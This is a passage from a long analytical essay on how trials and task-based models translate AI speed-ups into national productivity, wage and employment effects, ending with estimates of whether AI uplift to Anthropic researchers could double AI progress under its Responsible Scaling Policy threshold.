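| Complements, and adjusted for success | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks are substitutes (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, including rarely seen tasks | about 5 |

The success adjustment is probably too mild, because it assumes a failed attempt saves no time, when it can also waste time. The adjustment for complements is harsher than it sounds, because Anthropic's formula holds the division of time within each occupation fixed. Under that assumption, an elasticity of 0.5 gives exactly the same answer as Amdahl's law. For the software firm in the previous section, where AI made 30 percent of the work five times as fast, both give a gain of 32 percent. If workers can move their time to the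 bottlenecks, an elasticity of 0.5 lowers the estimate by less.

The last row of the table shows how much the estimate depends on the number of times a task must appear in the sample to count. Many tasks appear only a few times in a million conversations, so the analysts had to set a minimum. They chose 200 because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the larger sample doesn't independently confirm that figure. A minimum of 15 would have given about 5 points a year. The method either leaves a task out or assumes that everyone in the country does all of it with AI. With a low enough threshold, a larger sample would therefore raise the forecast even if nobody used AI more than before.

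### Queries and occupational tasks

METR objects to this step from conversations to occupations. An O*NET task is a group of tasks. One entry for secretaries covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Somebody who asks Claude to turn source material into a memo may well finish five times as fast, but that doesn't mean AI would speed up all the other work under that entry by as much.

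Suppose a secretary spends ten hours a week on this entry, including half an hour using Claude to write memos that would have taken two and a half hours by hand. The secretary now does 12 hours' worth of work in ten, a gain of 20 percent. Anthropic's method assumes that the whole entry has become five times as fast, a gain of 400 percent. The method adds up gains in logarithms, and on that scale it overstates this gain about ninefold. The true gain is smaller still if the secretary would not have written some of the memos without AI.

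METR thinks the 17 percent is probably too high. The O*NET weights describe how people worked before AI, and METR notes that an estimate with such weights would normally be a lower bound on the gain in value. But people also shift their work within each O*NET entry towards whatever AI speeds up, and nobody measures that shift. If they shift enough, even an enormous speed-up on the observed queries could bring almost no gain in value.

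A rough check against national figures supports this. If each of the 1.8 hours a week that American employees report using AI replaced five hours of ordinary work, they would already be producing 18 percent more than without AI. But U.S. productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, from all causes, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*. Either the fivefold speed-up doesn't hold across everything people use AI for, or most of the time saved goes into slack and low-value work. Either way, a forecaster can't estimate the gain in output by multiplying the speed-up by the hours of AI use.

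### What a fixed list of tasks leaves out

Other critics think these forecasts are too low. Both forecasts estimate how much AI lowers the cost of the tasks people do today, so neither includes better AI models, new kinds of work or faster science.

Merali tried to account for models improving. He keeps Acemoglu's 20 percent share of exposed tasks and a labour share of 0.57, but drops the 23 percent filter because AI costs so little to run compared with professional wages. In Merali's experiment, participants with AI earned 81 percent more per minute in base pay. If the time per task keeps falling by 8 percent a year, the productivity gain on exposed tasks reaches 175 percent by the middle of the decade. The national gain is then 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 percent over ten years, which is about 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

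Some of that increase comes from a change of units. Acemoglu's formula takes a cost saving, which can never exceed 100 percent, but Merali enters an increase in output per hour. Producing 175 percent more per hour means needing 64 percent less time, and entering that saving gives 7 percent. The logarithmic version of the formula, which suits large changes better, gives between 11 and 12 percent, or 16 percent with the speed-up Merali projects for the end of the decade. These are still large effects, and they assume that AI spreads to every exposed task and that a trend from chatbot tasks of under an hour continues for ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also keeps Acemoglu's framework but considers a wider range of occupations and newer evidence on cost savings. The results of all these forecasts depend almost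 entirely on the inputs rather than the formula.

New kinds of work are harder to include. Acemoglu's theory allows for them, but his 0.66 percent figure leaves them out, along with improvements to work that machines already do, such as better search engines or cheaper quality control in factories. He does discuss new tasks that are bad for society, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, which can raise GDP while making people worse off. That is a good reason to be cautious about GDP as a measure, but not to expect harmful new tasks to outnumber useful ones.

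Faster science could matter most because it can raise the growth rate of productivity, which a one-time saving doesn't. Suppose research accounts for 3 percent of GDP and AI makes it 50 percent more productive. Under Hulten's theorem, this is a single gain of about 1.2 percent. But if more productive research raises TFP growth from 1 to 1.5 percent a year, TFP will be 5 percent higher after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and the gap will keep widening. Acemoglu excludes this effect because he thought AI was unlikely to produce large scientific advances within a decade. AI systems have since produced original results in mathematics, though a new theorem may take decades to affect output, if it ever does. Anthropic says its estimate also omits innovation.

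Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, include research in the accounting. They separate the part of the economy that develops new products and methods from the part that uses them, and let AI raise productivity in the first. They conclude that AI is already affecting official U.S. productivity figures, and that software products and software research contributed half of the roughly 2 percent growth they studied. Much of that software has nothing to do with AI, so that share is not an estimate of AI's contribution.

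### Forecasts by industry

OECD economists have made forecasts between the two extremes. Their first, *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the estimate for 65 American industries and raised the top of the TFP range to 0.9 points. The predicted gains were largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

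The forecast assumes an average gain of 30 percent on exposed tasks, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent, so most of the difference between the two forecasts must come from other inputs, such as how much work AI can affect and how quickly firms adopt it. The 30 percent is a cautious reading of seven studies. Filippucci and colleagues point out that a worker who needs 40 percent less time for a task can complete 67 percent more such tasks in the same time. When they convert all seven results to output per hour, the average gain rises from 37 to 57 percent. The studies cover only coding, writing, consulting and customer service, so the forecast still uses a few occupations to represent all exposed work.

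Forecasting by industry lets researchers estimate how much Baumol's cost disease would reduce the total. If AI makes legal advice cheap but not nursing, people will spend a larger share of their income on nursing, where productivity has hardly changed. Filippucci and colleagues find that this effect would be small over the next decade.

When products are complements, moving workers to slow-growing sectors can raise total output. Allas's "ladder of leakage" makes the common mistake of counting the shift of activity towards these sectors as a loss, which suggests that a country would do better to prevent it. Suppose two industries are equally large, AI doubles productivity in one of them, and the elasticity of substitution between their products is 0.5. If workers can change industries, some move to the slower one and raise its output, and total output rises by 37 percent. If they have to stay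 where they are, total output rises by only 33 percent, because the faster industry produces more relative to the slower one and its prices fall further. Both figures are below the 41 percent that Hulten's theorem gives with fixed spending shares, so complementarity does reduce the gain, but keeping workers in the faster industry would reduce it further.

Differences in industry mix also limit how far a forecast for one country applies to another. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects the largest gains in countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and information services and adopt AI more widely. The projected gains are up to 50 percent smaller in several other G7 countries, even though the same tool saves the same time on each task.

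## How prices, wages and competition change the effect when everyone adopts

In the trials behind many national forecasts, only a small part of the market gets an AI tool, so prices, wages and the number of job openings stay the same. If everyone gets the tool, all three may change. Some of the benefit then goes to people who never used it, and some may disappear.

### The no-interference assumption

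A trial's estimate rests on two possible outcomes for each person, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it. Using only two assumes that a person's outcome doesn't depend on who else has AI. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption and usually treat it as part of Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption". It is reasonable for a painkiller, since one patient's pill doesn't affect another's headache, but much less reasonable for a freelancer when AI has also made rivals faster.

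To drop the assumption, let Y(1, p) be the average outcome for people with the tool, and Y(0, p) the average for people without it, when a share p of the market has it. A trial estimates

Y(1, p) − Y(0, p)

while the effect of universal adoption is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

In a small trial p is close to zero, so the outcomes of people without the tool closely approximate Y(0, 0). But nobody in the trial experiences Y(1, 1), the outcome for someone who has the tool when all their competitors have it too.

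Suppose 100 people apply for 10 identical jobs, and a tool that polishes applications makes its users twice as likely to get a job as non-users.

| Applicants with the tool | Chance with it | Chance without it | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 19.8% | 9.9% | 10 |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 10 |
| 100 | 10% | – | 10 |

Whether one applicant uses the tool or 50 do, a trial would correctly find that users are twice as likely as non-users to get a job. When all 100 use it, their chances are the same as when nobody did, but each of them now has to use it to avoid falling behind.

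The applicants in this example compete for a fixed number of jobs. A tool can also increase the total number of hires, for example by helping employers fill vacancies they would otherwise have left open. Many AI trials can't distinguish an increase in the total from a gain at competitors' expense. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by aleximas, describes a study in which customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16 percent. The chatbots enlarged the market if the extra buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, but if those buyers would have bought from another shop, the gain would shrink once that shop also had a chatbot.

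### A job-placement programme in France

Researchers have to vary how many people in a market get the treatment to measure interference. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), which studied a French programme for graduates under 30 who had been out of work for about six months or more. Private agencies gave them weekly meetings with a caseworker and received most of their fee only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

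The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered the programme: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. Eight months later, they compared how many of those who had been out of work at the start had found a stable job.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a stable job |
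|---|---|
| Offered the programme, against others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Not offered it, against people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| Offered it, against people in areas without the programme | +0.4 points |

Most of the first difference existed because the programme had made the comparison group worse off. An ordinary trial would have measured only that difference, so the programme would have looked like a success.

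Fewer than half of the unemployed people who were offered the programme took part. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 found a stable job because of it, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated job seekers in the same areas missed out on a job. Researchers who ignored displacement would have credited the programme with 57 jobs instead of 36, because they would have counted harm to the comparison group as a benefit to participants.

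The researchers warn against taking the net loss of 12 jobs too seriously. The displacement effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, and it appeared among men but not women, which nobody had predicted. Displacement also did not clearly increase with the share of people treated, perhaps because the experiment was too small to detect an increase. In any case, the gains were temporary, and after a year people offered the programme were no more likely to be in work than anyone else.

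Displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce. In depressed areas during the recession, untreated job seekers were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a stable job, while no clear effect appeared elsewhere. In the study's model, this is because when employers can't easily expand, a better search mostly helps one person get a job that another would have got. Other job seekers lose less when employers create jobs as good candidates appear.

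### College subsidies and wages

Interference can also work through wages, and then the untreated may gain. In 1998, Heckman, Lochner and Taber, in *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, used a model of the American economy to study a $500 increase in college tuition subsidies. The standard approach was to compare enrolment in places with different tuition fees and apply the result to the whole country, which assumes that wages stay fixed. Under that assumption, the subsidy raised college attendance by 5.3 percent. When wages could adjust, attendance rose by only 0.46 percent.

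A national subsidy produces more graduates, so employers can pay graduates less relative to other workers. A degree is then worth less, and most of the people the subsidy would otherwise have attracted decide not to enrol. A study of a few students who each received $500 would miss this effect because they would be too few to change wages.

The economists also simulated a $5,000 subsidy. Before counting the extra taxes that paid for it, people who would have gone to college anyway lost about $7,700 in lifetime earnings. People who didn't go to college either way gained about $9,500, because workers without degrees had become scarcer. The subsidy changed the pay of both groups even though it didn't change their decisions about college, so neither could serve as a comparison group for estimating its effect.

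These numbers come from a simulation, and they depend on how well people foresee wages. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that prospective students ignored the coming fall in graduate pay, the short-run rise in enrolment was much closer to the original estimate. Something similar could happen with AI skills. If early users earn more because few people have their skills, others may pay for training and then find the extra pay has gone.

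### Résumés and cover letters

Writing help for job seekers is the closest AI parallel to the French programme. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment run in June and July 2021 on 480,948 newcomers to an online labour market. A randomly chosen half got a tool that corrected errors in their profiles and suggested clearer wording. They were 8 percent more likely to be hired than the other half, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13 percent.

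Employers were just as happy with the workers they hired, giving an average rating of 8.84 out of 10 to those who had the tool and 8.835 to those who didn't. The researchers conclude that better writing helped employers recognise able workers and didn't trick them into hiring weak ones. But they say their experiment can't show whether the people who got the tool took jobs from others.

That leaves a wide range of possible effects on total hiring. If the newcomers competed only with each other for a fixed number of jobs, the tool could produce the same 8 percent gap without creating any jobs, because the half with the tool would gain about 4 percent and the other half would lose about 4 percent.

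Van Inwegen and colleagues expect little displacement, because the newcomers were also competing with workers already established on the site. This makes it more likely that the tool raised its users' chances of being hired by about 8 percent. But it doesn't show that employers hired more people in total, because established workers may have lost the jobs that the newcomers gained. Those losses could add up to as much as the newcomers' gains, even if each established worker lost too little for anyone to notice.

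Universal access to AI can also change what an employer learns from an application. Economists call an action a signal of ability if able people find it easier than others do, so that employers can infer ability from it. A cover letter tailored to a particular job is an example, because a weak candidate may not think it worth the effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies such letters on Freelancer.com, where workers bidding for coding jobs send a short written proposal and a price.

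Before chatbots, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because workers who put more effort into their proposals were also more likely to complete the job. After chatbots became common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

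Galdin and Silbert then used data from before chatbots to simulate the same market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, because able workers tended to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it. Average wages fell by 5 percent, but the total benefit to workers and employers together fell by only 1 percent, so most of the change was in who got the work.

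The simulation removes the signal completely and leaves out chatbots' other effects, such as making freelancers better at coding. The 19 percent is therefore an estimate of the effect of losing the signal alone, not a measurement of what happened on the site. It also doesn't contradict the résumé trial, in which a 2021 tool fixed people's mistakes but couldn't write tailored proposals. Giving a few freelancers a chatbot in 2022 would probably have helped them, because employers still trusted a well-tailored proposal, but that trust would have been worth less as more freelancers got chatbots.

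Consumers can gain from widespread adoption even if competition leaves most producers worse off. According to aleximas's summary of a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. But the thousand best-performing new books in each category each month were better than before, and readers can ignore the bad ones. The economists estimate that readers could eventually gain 25 to 50 percent more value from the market. Most authors may still be worse off, because they compete for a limited amount of readers' time.

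### When faster work creates or removes jobs

Higher productivity can increase or reduce the number of jobs in an occupation. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that the direction depends partly on how much more people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in sales when the price falls by 1 percent.

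Suppose AI makes translators 20 percent more productive and competition lowers the price of a translation by as much. If the elasticity is ε, customers buy about ε × 20 percent more. But each translator now produces 20 percent more, so the number of translators that firms need changes by roughly

(ε − 1) × 20%

| Elasticity of demand | Change in translations sold | Change in translators needed |
|---|---|---|
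| 0 | 0% | −20% |
| 0.5 | +10% | −10% |
| 1 | +20% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +30% | +10% |

The formula is an approximation for small changes. The exact results are −8.7 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and +9.5 percent at 1.5. A trial would measure the same 20 percent gain per translator in both cases, because it does not include customers' response to lower prices.

Prices may also fall by less than productivity rises. Agencies might keep some of the saving as profit, or translators' pay might be only half of an agency's costs. If the price falls by half as much, demand grows by half as much. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 15 percent, and the number of translators falls by 5 percent instead of rising by 10 percent.

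The elasticity also depends on the level of analysis. If one agency has the tool and its rivals don't, it can undercut them and take their customers. Its elasticity might be 3, so it would need about 40 percent more translators. Once every agency has the tool, none can win customers this way, and only the elasticity of the whole market matters. If that is 0.5, the industry will end up employing fewer translators, even if early adopters hired more at first. The European study of 12,000 firms found that adopters employed no fewer people, but this doesn't show what happens when all their competitors adopt too.

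In a survey of nearly 6,000 firms by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, raise output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, as aleximas reports. If prices fall in line with productivity, these forecasts imply a fairly low elasticity of about 0.6. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent. Neither group has a good way of knowing, because each executive can see only one firm and the outcome depends on what other firms do.

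The formula also holds only if customers still pay people for the work. Someone who translates a letter with a free chatbot no longer pays a translator, and lower translation fees won't bring them back. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online labour platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work grew. Freelancers who became faster with AI could still have less work than before.

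### Why a narrower gap in a trial can mean wider inequality

Acemoglu shows theoretically that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers more productive at some of their tasks, if it doesn't also create new tasks for them. So although weaker workers gained the most in both the customer-support study and the ChatGPT writing experiment, those results don't show that AI will reduce inequality.

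Suppose, as a simplified example, that paralegals prepare documents and lawyers advise clients. There are twice as many paralegals as lawyers, and each paralegal earns half as much as a lawyer. Clients need documents and advice together, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5.

1. In a trial, AI lets paralegals prepare 20 percent more documents an hour. Lawyers, who were already faster at preparing documents, gain little. The gap between the two groups narrows on this task.
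2. Every paralegal gets the tool. The supply of documents rises by 20 percent, while the supply of advice stays the same.
3. Extra documents are of limited use without more advice, so the price of a document falls by 31 percent relative to the price of advice (1/1.2² = 0.69).
4. Paralegals produce 20 percent more documents, but each is worth 31 percent less relative to advice. Their pay falls by 17 percent relative to lawyers' pay (1.2 × 0.69 = 0.83).

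AI made only the paralegals more productive, but their pay has fallen by almost 1 percent while lawyers' pay has risen by 19 percent. Lawyers now earn 2.4 times as much as paralegals, up from twice as much. The trial correctly showed who became faster, but it held the price of a document fixed.

The result reverses if clients can easily use more documents in place of advice. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, lawyers would end up earning 1.8 times as much as paralegals. The result also changes if AI enables paralegals to advise clients themselves, because the added competition would hold down lawyers' pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the more general point that a technology that opens expert work to more people can lower experts' wages while increasing employment in that work.

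Inequality also depends on who uses AI, and in a trial random assignment decides that. Aleximas points out that people in middle- and upper-income office jobs use AI most, and that in one survey managers used it at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Suppose AI makes low-paid users 30 percent more productive and well-paid users 10 percent more productive, but only a tenth of low-paid workers use it, compared with half of well-paid workers. Average productivity then rises by 3 percent in the low-paid group and 5 percent in the well-paid group. If pay follows productivity, the pay gap between the groups widens, even though low-paid users get a larger percentage gain than well-paid users.

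Some trials don't find that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker performers. In an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, also in the review by aleximas, an AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Owners who were already doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. The struggling owners may have been worse at judging which advice to follow.

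### Pay and hours in Denmark

Records of wages and employment include the effects of prices and competition, so they test these arguments better than another trial would. Some of the most detailed records come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could strongly affect and linked their answers to monthly government records up to December 2024. They found no clear change in AI users' earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch.

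Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The revised version raised that limit to 2 percent and found nothing larger among intensive users, people who reported big gains, or workers in occupations with flexible pay. Since effects were no larger where pay is flexible, rigid Danish wage agreements don't seem to explain the result.

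Workers saved only about 3 percent of their time on average. If all of that had gone into higher pay, earnings would have risen by about 3 percent, which even the looser limit rules out. The study therefore shows that a good part of a small saving didn't reach workers' pay within two years. It provides much less evidence about the effects of a 30 percent saving.

The method compares changes in pay and hours across workers and workplaces that used AI to different degrees. If AI reduces the demand for a whole occupation, people who don't use it may lose as much as those who do, and the comparison would show no effect. The French experiment had the same problem, because its comparison group was also affected. The data also end before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

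According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, employers gave people new tasks such as overseeing AI, and workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations where the tools were more relevant. Too few people moved to affect average earnings, and those who did may have been ambitious workers who would have moved anyway.

### The dispute over young workers

American payroll data suggest a larger effect on young workers. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's finding that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 16 percent in relative terms since ChatGPT's release. Employment of older workers in those occupations was stable. Trials had found that AI helps inexperienced workers most, so anyone extrapolating from them would probably have expected firms to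 want more inexperienced workers.

The two findings are compatible. If AI makes junior staff much more productive and demand for their work is inelastic, firms need fewer of them. Firms may also give the simple tasks to AI directly, or to senior staff who use it. A trial that gives the tool to people who already have jobs can't detect either effect.

A relative decline of 16 percent also doesn't mean that 16 percent of young people lost their jobs, because comparing exposed with less exposed occupations can overstate the total effect when people move between them. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in other occupations, and eight people move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 92 and 108 members, so employment in exposed occupations has fallen by 15 percent relative to the others, although everyone still has a job. If those eight had become unemployed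 instead, the relative decline would have been only 8 percent.

Economists also disagree about whether AI caused the decline. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, published on November 26, summarise the latest studies. An updated 2026 version of the payroll study still finds a substantial decline among young workers and no comparable gap for experienced ones. Researchers have found declines in junior hiring or employment in Sweden too. But several studies point the other way:

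- Lambert and Schindler find that the occupations most exposed to AI are often those that people can do from home. When they account for both, the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring becomes weaker.
- Fairlie and Wu find no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates.
- Arntz and colleagues find a negative but statistically insignificant association in Germany, where they consider the recession the main cause.
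- Ando and colleagues, using data from 110 economies, find that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior positions than for senior ones.

Some of these results are compatible. Graduates who can't find work in an exposed occupation may take other jobs, which would leave unemployment unchanged. The objection about remote work is harder to answer, because remote work could have reduced junior hiring even without chatbots, for example by making beginners harder to train. The payroll study deserves weight because it tracks actual employment, but its 16 percent figure can't yet be attributed to AI alone. The Danish study found no effect in early-career jobs, so the pattern among young Americans isn't universal.

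Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff, and randomly described the work to each manager as either standardised or complex. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This suggests that young workers are at risk mainly because firms give them simple tasks. But the managers were responding to an imaginary case, and they may choose differently when they have a budget to meet.

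Before the experiment, the managers had also been asked about their hiring over the next two years. On average, they expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, and to reduce their hiring of beginners even more. One firm can stop training beginners and recruit experienced people from its competitors, but if every firm does this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to recruit.

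## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

AI companies make the same kind of inference about their own staff. If AI makes their researchers much faster, the next model may arrive sooner and make them faster still. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a 2025 workshop about this possibility. Some observers expect the growing use of AI in AI research to accelerate progress rapidly and leave people less able to understand and control the technology. Others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

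Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, sets a formal safety threshold for AI's ability to do or speed up AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so doubling the pace by hiring people or buying chips would not cross the threshold.

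In April 2026 Anthropic applied this test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report published with the model. Technical staff had estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI (the geometric mean of their answers). Yet the company judged that the overall pace of progress had not come close to doubling. It estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times more uplift, or staff about 40 times as productive. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it.

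### What "four times as productive" could mean

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, points out that the number could describe several different things.

- Serial labour acceleration: how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and at their desks alike, for the company to do as well without AI as it does now with it.
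- Parallel labour acceleration: how many times more staff, with the same mix of skills and knowledge, the company would need to do as well without AI.
- Current-work acceleration: how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.

Having four times as many researchers speeds up research less than having the same researchers work four times as fast. If each of ten experiments depends on the result of the one before, extra people can't start the tenth any earlier. Current-work acceleration tends to be the highest of the three because current work includes Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done by hand.

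Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detail on what appears to be the same survey. In March 2026, 130 employees from the research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording discourages people from counting projects that exist only because of AI. The estimates still don't measure serial acceleration, because someone can code a project four times as fast and take just as long to decide what to do next. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than employees estimated, partly because many of them may not have thought hard about the question. METR, which tested a later Anthropic model, also suspects the answers were too high, though it didn't examine the survey's method.

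Greenblatt guesses, with little confidence, that the serial acceleration is about 1.55 times. If Greenblatt came to believe it was four times, the essay's median forecast for AI matching people at AI research would shorten from five years to about two and a half.

Even if every employee answered accurately, the company could have sped up less than its employees did on average. The people who gained most may not be the ones whose work everyone else was waiting for. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. The company also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

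### From research labour to AI progress

To get from faster staff to faster progress, Greenblatt uses a simple model:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the serial acceleration, and compute is the computing power available for experiments relative to its earlier level. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of research. If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, research goes about 2.15 times as fast.

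AI progress as a whole speeds up less than research does. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research, such as better algorithms, and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Total progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times the old pace. The pace of research doubles when labour is about 3.5 times as fast. For the pace of total progress to double, research must go 2.5 times as fast, which requires labour to be about 5.3 times as fast.

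Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they change the answer a great deal.

| Exponent on labour | Total progress if staff are 1.55 times as fast | Total progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Labour needed to double research | Labour needed to double total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 10× | 21× |
| 0.55 | 1.2× | 1.8× | 3.5× | 5.3× |
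| 0.7 | 1.2× | 2.1× | 2.7× | 3.7× |

With an exponent of 0.7, a true fourfold acceleration would already have more than doubled total progress and crossed Anthropic's threshold. If the acceleration is 1.55-fold, as Greenblatt guesses, no exponent in the table brings progress close to that threshold. The interpretation of the survey therefore matters at least as much as the choice of exponent.

Anthropic's estimate that doubling AI progress would take about a 40-fold researcher speedup implies an exponent of 0.25 in this model, slightly below Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt is very sceptical of the estimate, and understands that another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, would put the requirement at around eight times. A charitable reading is that Anthropic meant the speedup people would report in its survey, not the real one. If people exaggerate, their answers might average 40 by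 the time progress had doubled. But a company that uses such a conversion to decide whether its model is dangerous ought to explain it, and Greenblatt asks Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

### What eight times as much code implies

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain implied by the increase in code, though some colleagues dispute his conclusion.

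Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that the new code is as good as the old, and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

The elasticity between code and other work has little effect on the uplift when the starting point is an eightfold increase in code, but it matters a lot when the starting point is a speed-up on coding. If code and other work are complements, researchers move their time away from coding, so they can produce that much code only if AI has sped up coding enormously. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

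| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up on coding | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.6× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The elasticity of substitution cannot be zero here. If researchers spent half their time coding and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code.

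This stability is partly luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (e²). The uplift does change with the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa is quite uncertain about that share but keeps it at half throughout. At 30 percent, which is typical of software development in general, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times.

The more obvious objection is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's developer trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, a figure near the middle of that range, reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the simple model then gives an uplift of about 2.1.

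Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so most of the later growth can't have come from replacing concise human code with wordier AI code.

Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching long-running agents and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. In a version of the model where AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. All these versions assume that researchers spend their time where it adds most to research, but people may write more code simply because it has become fun.

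Kwa settles on a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. AI probably also helps with reading, analysis and writing, which would raise the figure. But combining a 30 percent coding share with the correction for verbosity gives 4.4^0.3, or about 1.56, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the two estimates differ by no more than the uncertainty in their inputs. Even the uncorrected 2.8 would make total progress only about 1.5 times as fast in Greenblatt's model.

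### Whether compute is a hard limit

These conversions all depend on what faster researchers can do with limited computing power. Anthropic argues that compute limits researchers because they have to test promising ideas at large scale before relying on them. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a month. If its researchers become four times as fast, they can prepare 40 experiments but still run only ten.

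But they can pick the best ten of the 40, try more ideas at small scale first, stop failing runs sooner or make the code more efficient. Labour can therefore replace some compute, and the disagreement is about how much. Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt thinks this formula is closer to the truth than a model with a strict bottleneck, but is unsure of the exact form. The next table keeps the same weights, holds compute fixed and varies the elasticity using the CES formula.

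| Elasticity between labour and compute | Total progress with 4× labour | With 40× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8× | 5.4× | no limit |
| 0.75 | 1.7× | 3.3× | 7.6× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 0.25 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

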